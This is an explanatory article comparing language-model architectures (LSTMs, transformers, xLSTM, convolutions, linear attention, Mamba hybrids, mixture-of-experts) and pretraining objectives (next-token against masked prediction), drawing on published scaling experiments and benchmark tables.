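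Experiments that compare architectures at an equal number of operations leave out the transformer's speed advantage. An LSTM could take far longer than a transformer to perform the same number of training operations on the same chips, so these comparisons probably understate how much engineers gained in practice by switching.

### Where in the text the LSTM falls behind

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text and with the same 1,024-token context as their transformers. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the token and position embeddings, and measured the loss at different positions in the context.

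LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of the context. The LSTMs' loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context. In this dataset, 100 tokens is about 70 words, which is shorter than many paragraphs.

This suggests that the LSTM's weakness is using long contexts, since it predicts as well as the transformer when there is little text to remember. The difference matters for how people came to use language models, because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from worked examples in its prompt, and a model that gains nothing from text more than 100 tokens back could hardly have done so. Kaplan and colleagues didn't work out how much more compute an LSTM would need to catch up.

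### A gap that grows with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using three families of small models:

- The modern transformer has the components that were standard by 2023.
- The retro transformer is the same network with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 versions.
- The LSTM has one layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017.

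The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All were trained to predict the next token on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with 40 tokens of training text per parameter. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, depends on the architecture and the size of the model. So for each architecture, the team tried eight rates at each of 11 model sizes in short runs and fitted a curve to the best rates. They then plotted loss against compute and kept the models with the lowest loss for the compute used.

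The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both losses are poor by today's standards, equivalent to perplexities of about 200 and 81.

The gap widens because the two architectures have different scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.9 on this text, since nobody can predict every token. They fitted the rest of the loss with the formula

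L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and A and α are constants for each family. If two families had different values of A but the same exponent α, the worse one would need the same multiple of compute at every scale. A difference in α means that one family gets more out of every increase in compute, so the multiple itself changes. The fitted exponents look close together, but they have large effects:

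| Model | Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% | about 1,700 times |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% | about 31,000 times |

(Reducible loss is the part above 1.9. The last two columns follow from the exponents.)

By these fits, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate of 60 times from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and one of 20 to 50 times, at around 10¹⁹ operations, from Sanderson and colleagues. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at around 10¹³ operations. Below that the LSTM would be the better choice,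 so a researcher who compared the two at very small scale could reasonably have seen little reason to switch.

### What later improvements to the transformer added

Gundlach and colleagues tested several of the many changes engineers have made to the transformer since 2017. They reverted one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

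| Component | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (the nonlinear function in the feedforward step) | GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the network represents word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (rescaling vectors to a standard size) | After each step to before it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | under 1.05 |
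| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains in the table. Four components differ between the retro and modern transformers, and multiplying their separate gains predicts a total of 3.55. But the fitted curves for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.33 at the same loss, although comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. The separate ablations probably overstate each gain, because a component reverted to its older version no longer suits the rest of the network.

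The retro transformer's scaling exponent was also close to the modern one's, at 0.089 against 0.093, and changing the optimiser had little effect on the exponent either. Dividing the total gap of 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a factor of about 6 for the switch from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer. Even at this small scale, that switch mattered much more than the later refinements. These figures only measure efficiency, though, and some of the refinements, such as better normalisation, also make training less likely to break down, which could be worth a lot in a run that costs millions of dollars.

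### How reliable is the growing gap?

The evidence for a growing gap comes from very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiment had about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-1 and a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The fits are tight, but small changes in the exponents greatly change predictions far outside the measured range. Gundlach and colleagues used the LSTM comparison in a wider estimate of algorithmic progress up to 2023, which they put at 3,360 times. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, making the difference in exponents 25 percent smaller cut that estimate to 485 times, and making it 25 percent larger raised it to 35,860 times.

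The LSTMs' parameters were also distributed unusually. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 384 numbers, the lookup table takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The layers of the largest transformer have about 16 million. The LSTM also uses the lookup table to score every possible next token, so most of its compute went into scoring and very little into processing the context. Some of the difference in exponents may therefore come from making a single layer wider instead of adding layers. But Gundlach and colleagues also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size.

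The length of the text probably biased the comparison in both directions. The models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found that most of the LSTM's disadvantage comes after the first 100, so longer sequences might have widened the gap. But the team also followed the 2017 recipe in cutting off the LSTM's training signal after 32 tokens, so the LSTM was not directly trained to carry information further than that. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

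Transformers have also had years of tuning that LSTMs haven't, and a single setting can make a large difference. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it from a small LSTM, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9, which is two-thirds of the distance between the two thresholds at which they measured the gap. They matched the tuning of the learning rate across families, but accept that an extensive search at every size might find better ways to scale an LSTM.

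Earlier research is mixed on whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) that found little change in scaling exponents across architectures, along with theories in which the exponents depend mostly on the data. If those results carried over to the LSTM, the transformer's advantage would be constant. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a plain LSTM is several times less efficient than a transformer in small language models. The gap probably also grows for a while with scale, but the figure of 77 is much less certain.

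### LSTMs redesigned for modern chips

If recurrence were the real weakness, better recurrent networks should fall behind too. The strongest evidence against this comes from xLSTM, a family of networks introduced in 2024 by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the inventors of the LSTM. The version that the group has scaled up uses a cell named mLSTM, which stores a matrix instead of a vector:

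Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

The gates fₜ and iₜ control how much of its old memory the cell keeps and how much new information it adds. The cell stores an entry by adding the product of the value vₜ and the key kₜ to the matrix, and multiplying the matrix by a query later retrieves the values whose keys match the query. Because the gates no longer depend on the previous output, the chip can process many positions at once. The mLSTM therefore has the keys, values and parallel training of a transformer, but its memory has a fixed size and it doesn't compare every pair of tokens.

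Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared xLSTM, a recurrent network, with the transformer design of Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The largest run used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-3. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute across the whole range.

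The exponents were also nearly the same. At 22 training tokens per parameter, they were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, so if anything the transformer improved slightly faster. (Beck and colleagues didn't subtract an irreducible loss, so these exponents aren't comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues.) For models trained with the best balance of size and data, the two architectures had about the same loss at the same size. Beck and colleagues think xLSTM does better at equal compute because its recurrence takes less compute than attention, so the network can be bigger. Its advantage grew with the length of the training sequences. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM also took 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size to produce its first token.

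This comparison measured only loss and speed and did not test what the models could do, which is a large gap. Three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM.

At Apple, Danieli and colleagues kept the LSTM's nonlinear gates and changed how it is trained. Their method guesses the states at all positions, treats the updates as one large system of equations, and corrects all the states together. Three rounds of corrections were enough for the networks they tested, and the method was up to 665 times faster than going through the text in order. To keep the computation manageable, they had to simplify the LSTM so that each number in the state depends on its own past but not on the other numbers. Mishra and colleagues object that this simplification gives up much of what a nonlinear network can represent.

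The simplified LSTM nonetheless reached a perplexity of 9.16 with about 7 billion parameters, against 9.55 for a transformer trained on the same data. Results on standard tests were mixed. The LSTM did better on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (37.5 percent against 34.3), but worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to (57.7 against 61.5). The network around the LSTM also had extra components that the transformer lacked, including a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens. This shows that an LSTM can be competitive at this size, but the extra components may account for some of its performance.

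Recurrence can even be an advantage. Danieli and colleagues trained single-layer networks to determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The LSTM got every answer right, while the transformer got 53 percent, about as good as guessing. An LSTM only has to flip one number in its state whenever it reads a one, but a transformer has no running state to update.

Mishra and colleagues argue that the plain LSTM fell behind mainly because its state is too small. Engineers can't simply enlarge it, because making the state vector ten times as long makes each matrix that updates it a hundred times as large. A matrix state holds far more numbers for the same number of parameters. In their tests of retrieval from real documents, nonlinear networks with vector states scored about 20 points lower than recurrent networks with matrix states. The networks with matrix states also had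 linear updates, so this comparison alone can't prove that size was the cause. Those networks were still worse than transformers at finding specific facts earlier in a text, where direct access to every token helps.

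## Could a different modern architecture replace the transformer?

A different architecture could probably replace most of the transformer. Several leading open models of 2026 use full attention in only about a quarter of their layers, and in controlled tests such hybrids have matched or beaten ordinary transformers. Networks with no attention at all do well on standard tests but are unreliable at looking up facts in their prompts.

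### Pretrained convolutions

By 2021 almost every pretrained language model was a transformer, so it was easy to credit the transformer with the benefits of pretraining. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of architecture and pretraining by pretraining convolutional networks. A convolution updates each token's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors in a small window around it. In the simplest version, the window is seven tokens wide and the weights depend only on distance, not on what the tokens are. Another version, the dilated convolution, uses windows of up to 31 tokens.

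All the networks had about 230 million parameters. The team pretrained them to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned them on each task. It also trained copies on the tasks without pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of the transformer and the dilated convolution in percent.

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained | Convolution, from scratch | Convolution, pretrained |
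|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84.8 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from reviews) | 78.4 | 92.1 | 79.0 | 92.1 |
| TREC (types of question) | 78.0 | 93.6 | 79.6 | 94.2 |
| AG News (topics) | 84.3 | 93.5 | 81.2 | 93.3 |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 77.2 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |

Tay and colleagues compared a convolution and a transformer, each with and without pretraining. The GPT-1 ablations had covered only some of these four combinations. Pretraining helped the convolution about as much as the transformer on most tasks, so the benefit of pretraining doesn't depend on self-attention. Tay and colleagues conclude that researchers had treated two separate advances, pretraining and the transformer architecture, as one.

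The convolutions did much worse than the transformer on tasks that involve comparing two texts. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, they scored about 70 against the transformer's 90. On MultiNLI, where it has to compare two sentences, they scored about 75 percent against 84. A convolution's small window can't match a word in the question with a word far away in the passage. Adding a single attention layer to the part of the network that processes the input raised the MultiNLI score to about 83.

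The part of each network that writes the output still used attention to read the input. The tasks in the table also mostly require recognising a tone or a topic, which is very different from holding a conversation.

### Designs that stop improving with size

A year later, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google and DeepMind, including three of the same researchers, tested whether such alternatives hold up in larger models. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), they trained over 100 models with ten architectures on the same web text. The table shows five of these architectures at up to three sizes: base (about 220 million parameters), large (0.7 to 1 billion) and XL (2 to 3 billion). SuperGLUE is a set of difficult language-understanding tests.

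| Architecture | Loss: base, large, XL | SuperGLUE: base, large, XL |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.75, 1.61, 1.49 | 74.0, 78.3, 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer (attention and convolutions, found by automated search) | 1.79, 1.62, 1.55 | 70.5, 77.1, 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.95, 1.76, 1.75 | 63.6, 65.6, 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer (mixes input tokens without attention) | 1.90, 1.73, 1.61 | 58.1, 47.8, 58.9 |
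| Performer (a cheap approximation of attention) | 2.23, 2.16, not trained | 53.4, 52.4, not trained |

Tripling the size of the convolutional model from large to XL hardly changed its loss and slightly lowered its SuperGLUE score. The Performer barely improved either. Of the ten architectures, the ordinary transformer gained the most from additional compute, though it wasn't always the best model at a given size.

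Loss can also be a poor predictor of downstream performance across architectures. The XL Mixer had the same loss (1.61) as the large transformer but scored almost 20 points lower on SuperGLUE. This is a reason for caution about the xLSTM scaling results, which are based on loss.

The comparison probably favored the transformer somewhat, because every architecture used a training recipe developed for T5, a transformer. Some of the others might have scaled better with their own settings. Tay and colleagues advised against risking an expensive training run on a design that drastically changes attention, and suggested that this risk was one reason the largest models of the time were so conventional.

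### A memory of fixed size

The Performer belongs to a family named linear attention, which has improved a great deal since 2022. The idea is to leave out the softmax. The output for a query q is then a sum over all earlier tokens that can be rearranged:

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the network can keep it as a single matrix S and add vₜkₜᵀ at each new token. The mLSTM uses the same kind of matrix memory. State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, have a similar design, derived from equations for physical systems. Their state also has a fixed size, and each token determines how much of the old state to keep and what to add. In both families the updates are linear, so a chip can combine them in pairs and process the whole text in parallel during training.

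A fixed-size memory replaces the transformer's growing store of keys and values (the KV cache), so the work per generated token no longer grows with the length of the text. But the memory has to store many facts in the same space.

Suppose the network stores the value 5 for Ann under the key (1, 0), and then 2 for Bob under the key (0.6, 0.8). After both additions the memory is (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6). Multiplying it by Ann's key gives 6.2 instead of 5, because the two keys overlap.

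A refinement, the delta rule, reads the memory before writing to it and stores only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 1, the network writes 2 − 3 = −1 instead of 2, because the memory already returns 3 for Bob's key before anything about Bob is stored.

| Update | Answer for Ann (should be 5) | Answer for Bob (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
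| Plain addition | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Delta rule | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The latest entry is now exact, but the older one is still slightly wrong. Perpendicular keys would avoid this error, but if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be perpendicular to one another. Attention stores each key-value pair separately and can give nearly all the weight to the one that matches.

### Mamba and hybrids at 8 billion parameters

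In an NVIDIA study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, Mamba and its faster successor Mamba-2 on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. They then trained the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba's inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, took part in the study.

The transformer stored 262,144 numbers for each token of text. At two bytes per number, a prompt of 128,000 tokens would take up about 67 gigabytes. Mamba-2 stored about 59 million numbers regardless of the text's length, as many as the transformer stored for 224 tokens.

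Mamba-2 did as well as the transformer on common-sense tests but much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, and with five worked examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29 percent and the transformer 46, while guessing would give 25. When the lettered options were removed and the models rated the text of each answer instead, Mamba-2 scored 38 and the transformer 39. Mamba-2 had apparently learned the material but couldn't match the right answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens it could mostly do this, and the gap on the standard version shrank to 1.4 points.

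Even with more training, both Mamba models made mistakes on a simpler task, which was to read a list of names and phone numbers and then give one person's number. Their mistakes began at about 500 tokens, while the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096, the length of its training texts. The Mamba models' wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, as one would expect if the entries had blurred together.

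Waleffe and colleagues then built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feedforward layers and only 4 attention layers. In experiments with small models, loss had been lowest when about 8 percent of the layers were attention. The hybrid averaged 55.8 on 12 standard tests, compared with 54.7 for pure Mamba-2 and 53.2 for the transformer. The team predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer after long prompts. A version adapted to long texts looked up phone numbers perfectly in lists of more than 150,000 tokens, though the long-context hybrids had trouble with some questions that draw on several documents.

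Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found a similar advantage with linear attention. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. The hybrid's linear layers used the delta rule with finer control over what to forget. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 51.0 for the hybrid, 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for a hybrid with an older form of the delta rule.

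According to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), Moonshot got its best results at equal compute with three linear layers for each attention layer, and nearly matched them with equal numbers of each. At three to one, three-quarters of the layers need no KV cache, which fits the reported cache saving of up to 75 percent. Generation was up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot was testing its own design, but the hybrid's lead is large enough that it is unlikely to be worse.

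### Sixty-four models on one dataset

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared transformers with three families of linear models under tighter controls. The 64 models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and nearly all were trained on a trillion tokens of the same filtered web text. Keeping the data the same was essential because changing the dataset can affect scores more than changing the architecture.

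The linear families were Mamba-2, gated linear attention, which lets old entries fade and adds new ones, and Gated DeltaNet, which also uses the delta rule. Allen-Zhu gave them memories of the same size and the same division of parameters between layers, and in almost every case trained them on identical batches in the same order. Each configuration ran at two or three learning rates chosen from a wider search. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with different random seeds.

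Half of the configurations included Canon layers, an addition that Allen-Zhu had developed on small artificial tasks. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Training sets the weights w in a Canon layer, which add less than 0.2 percent to the model's parameters. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. To predict "Curie", a transformer can first use attention to copy information about "Marie" into the vector for the first "Curie", so that a later layer can find what followed "Marie". A Canon layer does this copying directly, which leaves attention free for the search.

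The results at 8 billion parameters were as follows. Where there are two numbers, the second is with Canon layers.

| Architecture | Average of 13 standard tests | MMLU | Questions about a given passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 64.7, 64.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3, 67.2 | 61.6, 61.6 | 61.4, 60.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6, 68.0 | 61.3, 63.0 | 61.0, 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0, 68.2 | 63.1, 64.0 | 61.3, 62.1 |

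The transformer with Canon layers matched the original transformer's MMLU score after training on about 30 percent fewer tokens. It also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so the reduction is the combined effect of both changes.

Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size without Canon layers, but with them the two averages were never more than 0.3 points apart and the training losses were nearly the same. Allen-Zhu suspects that the delta rule had mostly been helping the network use neighboring tokens, which a much simpler component can do. Earlier experiments at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research, had shown almost none of these differences.

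At this size, every linear model scores higher than the plain transformer on the standard tests, but lower when the answer is in the prompt. In Allen-Zhu's simplest test, the prompt gives five people's birth years, with unrelated text in between, and asks for the first person's. All the models scored at least 99 percent without the extra text. With 2,000 tokens of it, both 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97 percent, while the best linear model fell to 68 percent.

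Each layer of the large linear models had a memory of about a million numbers, far more than five birth years need. Allen-Zhu therefore thinks the models have enough memory but are slow to learn what to keep. A shortage of memory is still hard to rule out completely, because a model that doesn't know what the question will be may try to keep much else from the text.

Models with attention also struggled to combine two facts from a prompt. When the prompt gave Ann's birth year and said that Bob was born in the same year, most models did little better than chance at giving Bob's year. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about half right, compared with a third by chance, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

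### Mixture-of-experts

The most widespread change to the transformer leaves attention alone. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feedforward step with many alternative feedforward networks, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. In the compute formula C ≈ 6ND, N then counts only the active parameters. Kimi Linear, with 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters active, needs about a sixteenth of the training compute of a model that uses all 48 billion, although the hardware still has to store every expert.

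The 2022 scaling experiments by Tay and colleagues included an early example, the Switch Transformer. Its base version had 2 billion parameters but used only 11 percent more computation than the base transformer. Its loss was 1.66, compared with 1.75 for the base transformer and 1.61 for the large one, which used three times as much computation. So adding experts achieved almost two-thirds of the large model's improvement in loss with little extra computation. On SuperGLUE, however, the Switch model scored 74.1, about the same as the base transformer's 74.0 and well below the large one's 78.3.

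The method has since become standard. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes every major open model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to the news site Forkast.

### What open models use in 2026

Leading open models now differ mainly in how they handle distant text:

| Model | Attention |
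|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Full attention |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Compressed forms of attention |
| Laguna S 2.1 (Poolside) | 12 layers with full attention, 36 limited to a window of nearby tokens |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 24 layers with full attention, 69 with linear attention |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 16 layers with full attention, 48 with Gated DeltaNet |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | One layer with full attention for every three with linear attention |
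| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Attention and Mamba-2 |

Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* gives the layer counts for Laguna, Kimi and Solar, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gives those for Qwen. AI Pulse's *Open-Weight and Specialized Models Are Rewriting the Deployment Calculus* (2026) describes the Nemotron design.

Hybrids are competitive with the best other designs. OpenRouter's *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the hybrid Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked second among open models on a general index of ability, with 48 points to GLM 5.2's 51. The two models also differ in data and post-training, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

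Developers mostly say they are moving away from full attention to save computation and memory. Moonshot's researchers say that long prompts and reinforcement learning are slowed by the growing KV cache and by computation that rises with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek kept attention but reduced the computation and memory it needs. According to the agency Digital Applied, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 27 percent as much computation per token and 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, at a million tokens.

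All the models in the table keep some attention. Allen-Zhu's results suggest that linear layers are good at storing knowledge and handling nearby words, but that attention is needed to find information further back in the text. This is more specific than the usual explanation, which is that linear layers save money and attention preserves quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether they have made the same change.

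## Does the model have to be trained to predict the next token?

Most of the networks compared so far learned to predict the next token, whatever their architecture. That objective isn't strictly necessary, because networks that learn by filling in hidden words can now answer exam questions and hold a conversation. Next-token prediction still takes less compute to train a model that writes. In a comparison from October 2026, the alternatives needed 3 to 13 times as much compute to predict text equally well.

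### Why predicting text might require understanding it

A network that predicts text well has to pick up whatever makes one continuation more likely than another. Often this is grammar: "the keys to the cabinet" will probably continue with "are" and not "is". Sometimes it is a fact, as after "the capital of France is". And sometimes it is an inference:

> The shop opened at nine. Lena arrived forty minutes early, at twenty past

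The next word is almost certainly "eight", which appears nowhere in the text. The loss at this position falls as a model learns more (the probabilities are invented):

| What the model has learned | Probability of "eight" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of the day comes next | 1/12 | 2.48 |
| The hour is close to nine | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| Forty minutes before nine is 8:20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training therefore favors a network that can do the subtraction over one that can't. Synthesis AI argues on its company blog that almost any problem can be written as a text to continue, because people created languages to describe the world. The writer James Somers goes further, as Newport recounts in *When it Comes to AI*. Somers starts by defining thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and concludes that language models do something similar.

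A network can also get the right answer by a shortcut. The rule "if someone is early, name the hour before" gives "eight" here too. It fails if Lena is ninety minutes early and arrives at half past seven, but a network that used it could usually be right if most people in its training text are only a little early. An essay in The Gradient raises this objection and cites evidence that models can predict sequences very well using many odd rules of thumb, without a model of the world that produced those sequences. One of its examples is OthelloGPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.

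Inferences like Lena's arrival time are also rare. If one token in a thousand requires such an inference, moving from the second row of the table to the third lowers the average loss by only about 0.001. So prediction rewards understanding, but we can't determine from this argument how much understanding a given amount of training will produce.

The argument also applies to predicting tokens other than the next one. If someone blanked out "eight" in the middle of a finished story, a network would need to do the same subtraction to fill it in. Only experiments can show whether one way of predicting text works better than another.

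### Language modelling against translation and labelled tasks

In 2018 researchers had good reasons to consider other ways of pretraining. Translation, for example, seems to require working out what a sentence means. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) pretrained the same two-layer LSTM on 19 tasks and combinations of tasks. They then froze it and trained a small network on top for each of the nine GLUE tests. Their language models predicted words in both directions, as ELMo did.

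| Pretraining task | Training examples | GLUE average | CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | none | 68.2 | 16.9 |
| Language modelling, larger dataset | 30 million | 70.4 | 30.7 |
| Language modelling, smaller dataset | 4 million | 70.1 | 30.8 |
| English to German translation | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 16.7 |
| English to Russian translation | 3.2 million | 68.4 | 16.8 |
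| Does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | 69.1 | 16.7 |
| Predicting replies on Reddit | 18 million | 66.9 | 15.3 |

Language modelling did best, and the amount of data doesn't explain why, since the smaller language modelling dataset was about as large as the translation datasets. But the margins are tiny, and CoLA alone accounts for about 70 percent of the larger language model's lead over random weights.

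The random LSTM did so well partly because the design passed the word vectors straight through to the network on top. Those vectors came from ELMo's language-model training, so every row of the table includes some pretraining, and the experiment measures only what each task added to it. Language modelling could also scale much further, because it needs neither labels nor translations.

### Filling gaps instead of continuing

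The most successful early rival to next-token prediction was masked prediction, the objective behind BERT. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of it, in which the mask covers everything to the right. Other objectives damage the text in other ways. This is what they do to "Lena arrived early and waited outside the shop":

| Objective | Input | Output to learn |
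|---|---|---|
| Next token | Lena arrived early and | waited |
| Prefix (continue from a random point) | Lena arrived early and | waited outside the shop |
| Masked words | Lena arrived (gap) and waited (gap) the shop | early, outside |
| Masked spans | Lena (gap 1) and waited outside (gap 2) | gap 1: arrived early; gap 2: the shop |
| Unscrambling | shop early the Lena waited and outside arrived | the original sentence |

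*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, tested several pretraining objectives. T5 is an encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one half reads the input in both directions and the other half writes the output. The team pretrained a copy of the model with each objective, then fine-tuned each copy on every benchmark task.

| Objective | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English to German |
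|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| Masked words, BERT style | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 | 26.8 |
| Masked words, predicting only the missing text | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Unscrambling | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 26.1 |

Models trained to fill gaps in text did better on tests of understanding than models trained to continue it, while translation scores hardly differed. The details of the masking made little difference. Even hiding half of the words instead of 15 percent lowered the GLUE score by only two points. Models trained to unscramble text did poorly, which shows that not every way of reconstructing text works well.

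Some of the advantage of masked prediction probably comes from letting positions attend to text on both sides. In the same paper, an ordinary next-token transformer, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, scored 53.8 on SQuAD. A transformer that also learned by continuing text, but whose input positions could attend in both directions, scored 76.9.

These results helped make masked prediction look like the better choice for models that would be fine-tuned. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested whether this also held for models given only a prompt. They trained six combinations of architecture and objective, each on 168 billion tokens of web text with roughly equal compute. The models with a single stack of layers had 4.8 billion parameters, and the encoder-decoders had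 11 billion.

Without fine-tuning, the ordinary next-token transformer scored highest, averaging 44.2 percent on about 30 tests. An encoder-decoder trained to continue text averaged 39.9, and guessing would give 32.9. The team left models trained to fill in masked text out of this comparison because they couldn't respond usefully to a prompt. It then fine-tuned all six models on a large mixture of tasks phrased as prompts. The order reversed, and the encoder-decoder trained on masked text scored highest.

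So GPT-3 seemed more capable partly because its training matched the way it was used. It had learned to continue texts, and a prompt is the start of a text. This match helps most on tests such as LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA accounted for much of the next-token model's lead on some of the tests.

Much of what a network learns also carries over from one objective to the other. Wang, Roberts and colleagues switched a next-token model to masked prediction. It then needed only 30 percent as many tokens as a masked model trained from scratch to reach the same loss. For a switch in the opposite direction, the figure was 63 percent. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) also reports that starting with next-token prediction and finishing with masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone, even for models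 meant only to analyse text.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found limits to this. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair had the same data, shape and recipe, and differed only in their objective and the direction of attention. The masked models were better at classification and search, and the next-token models were better at generating text. Training the models on another 50 billion tokens with the opposite objective didn't close the gap. On MultiNLI, a masked model with 400 million parameters still beat a converted next-token model with 1 billion. The conversion may have been too short, though, since it added only a few percent to the training, whereas the second objective took up almost a quarter of the training in the strongest 2022 result.

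### Why generation favors the next token

Multiplying the probabilities a next-token model assigns to each token in a text gives the exact probability it assigns to the whole text. To generate text, the model predicts the next token as it did in training, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Because no position depends on later ones, the entries in the model's KV cache stay valid as the text grows.

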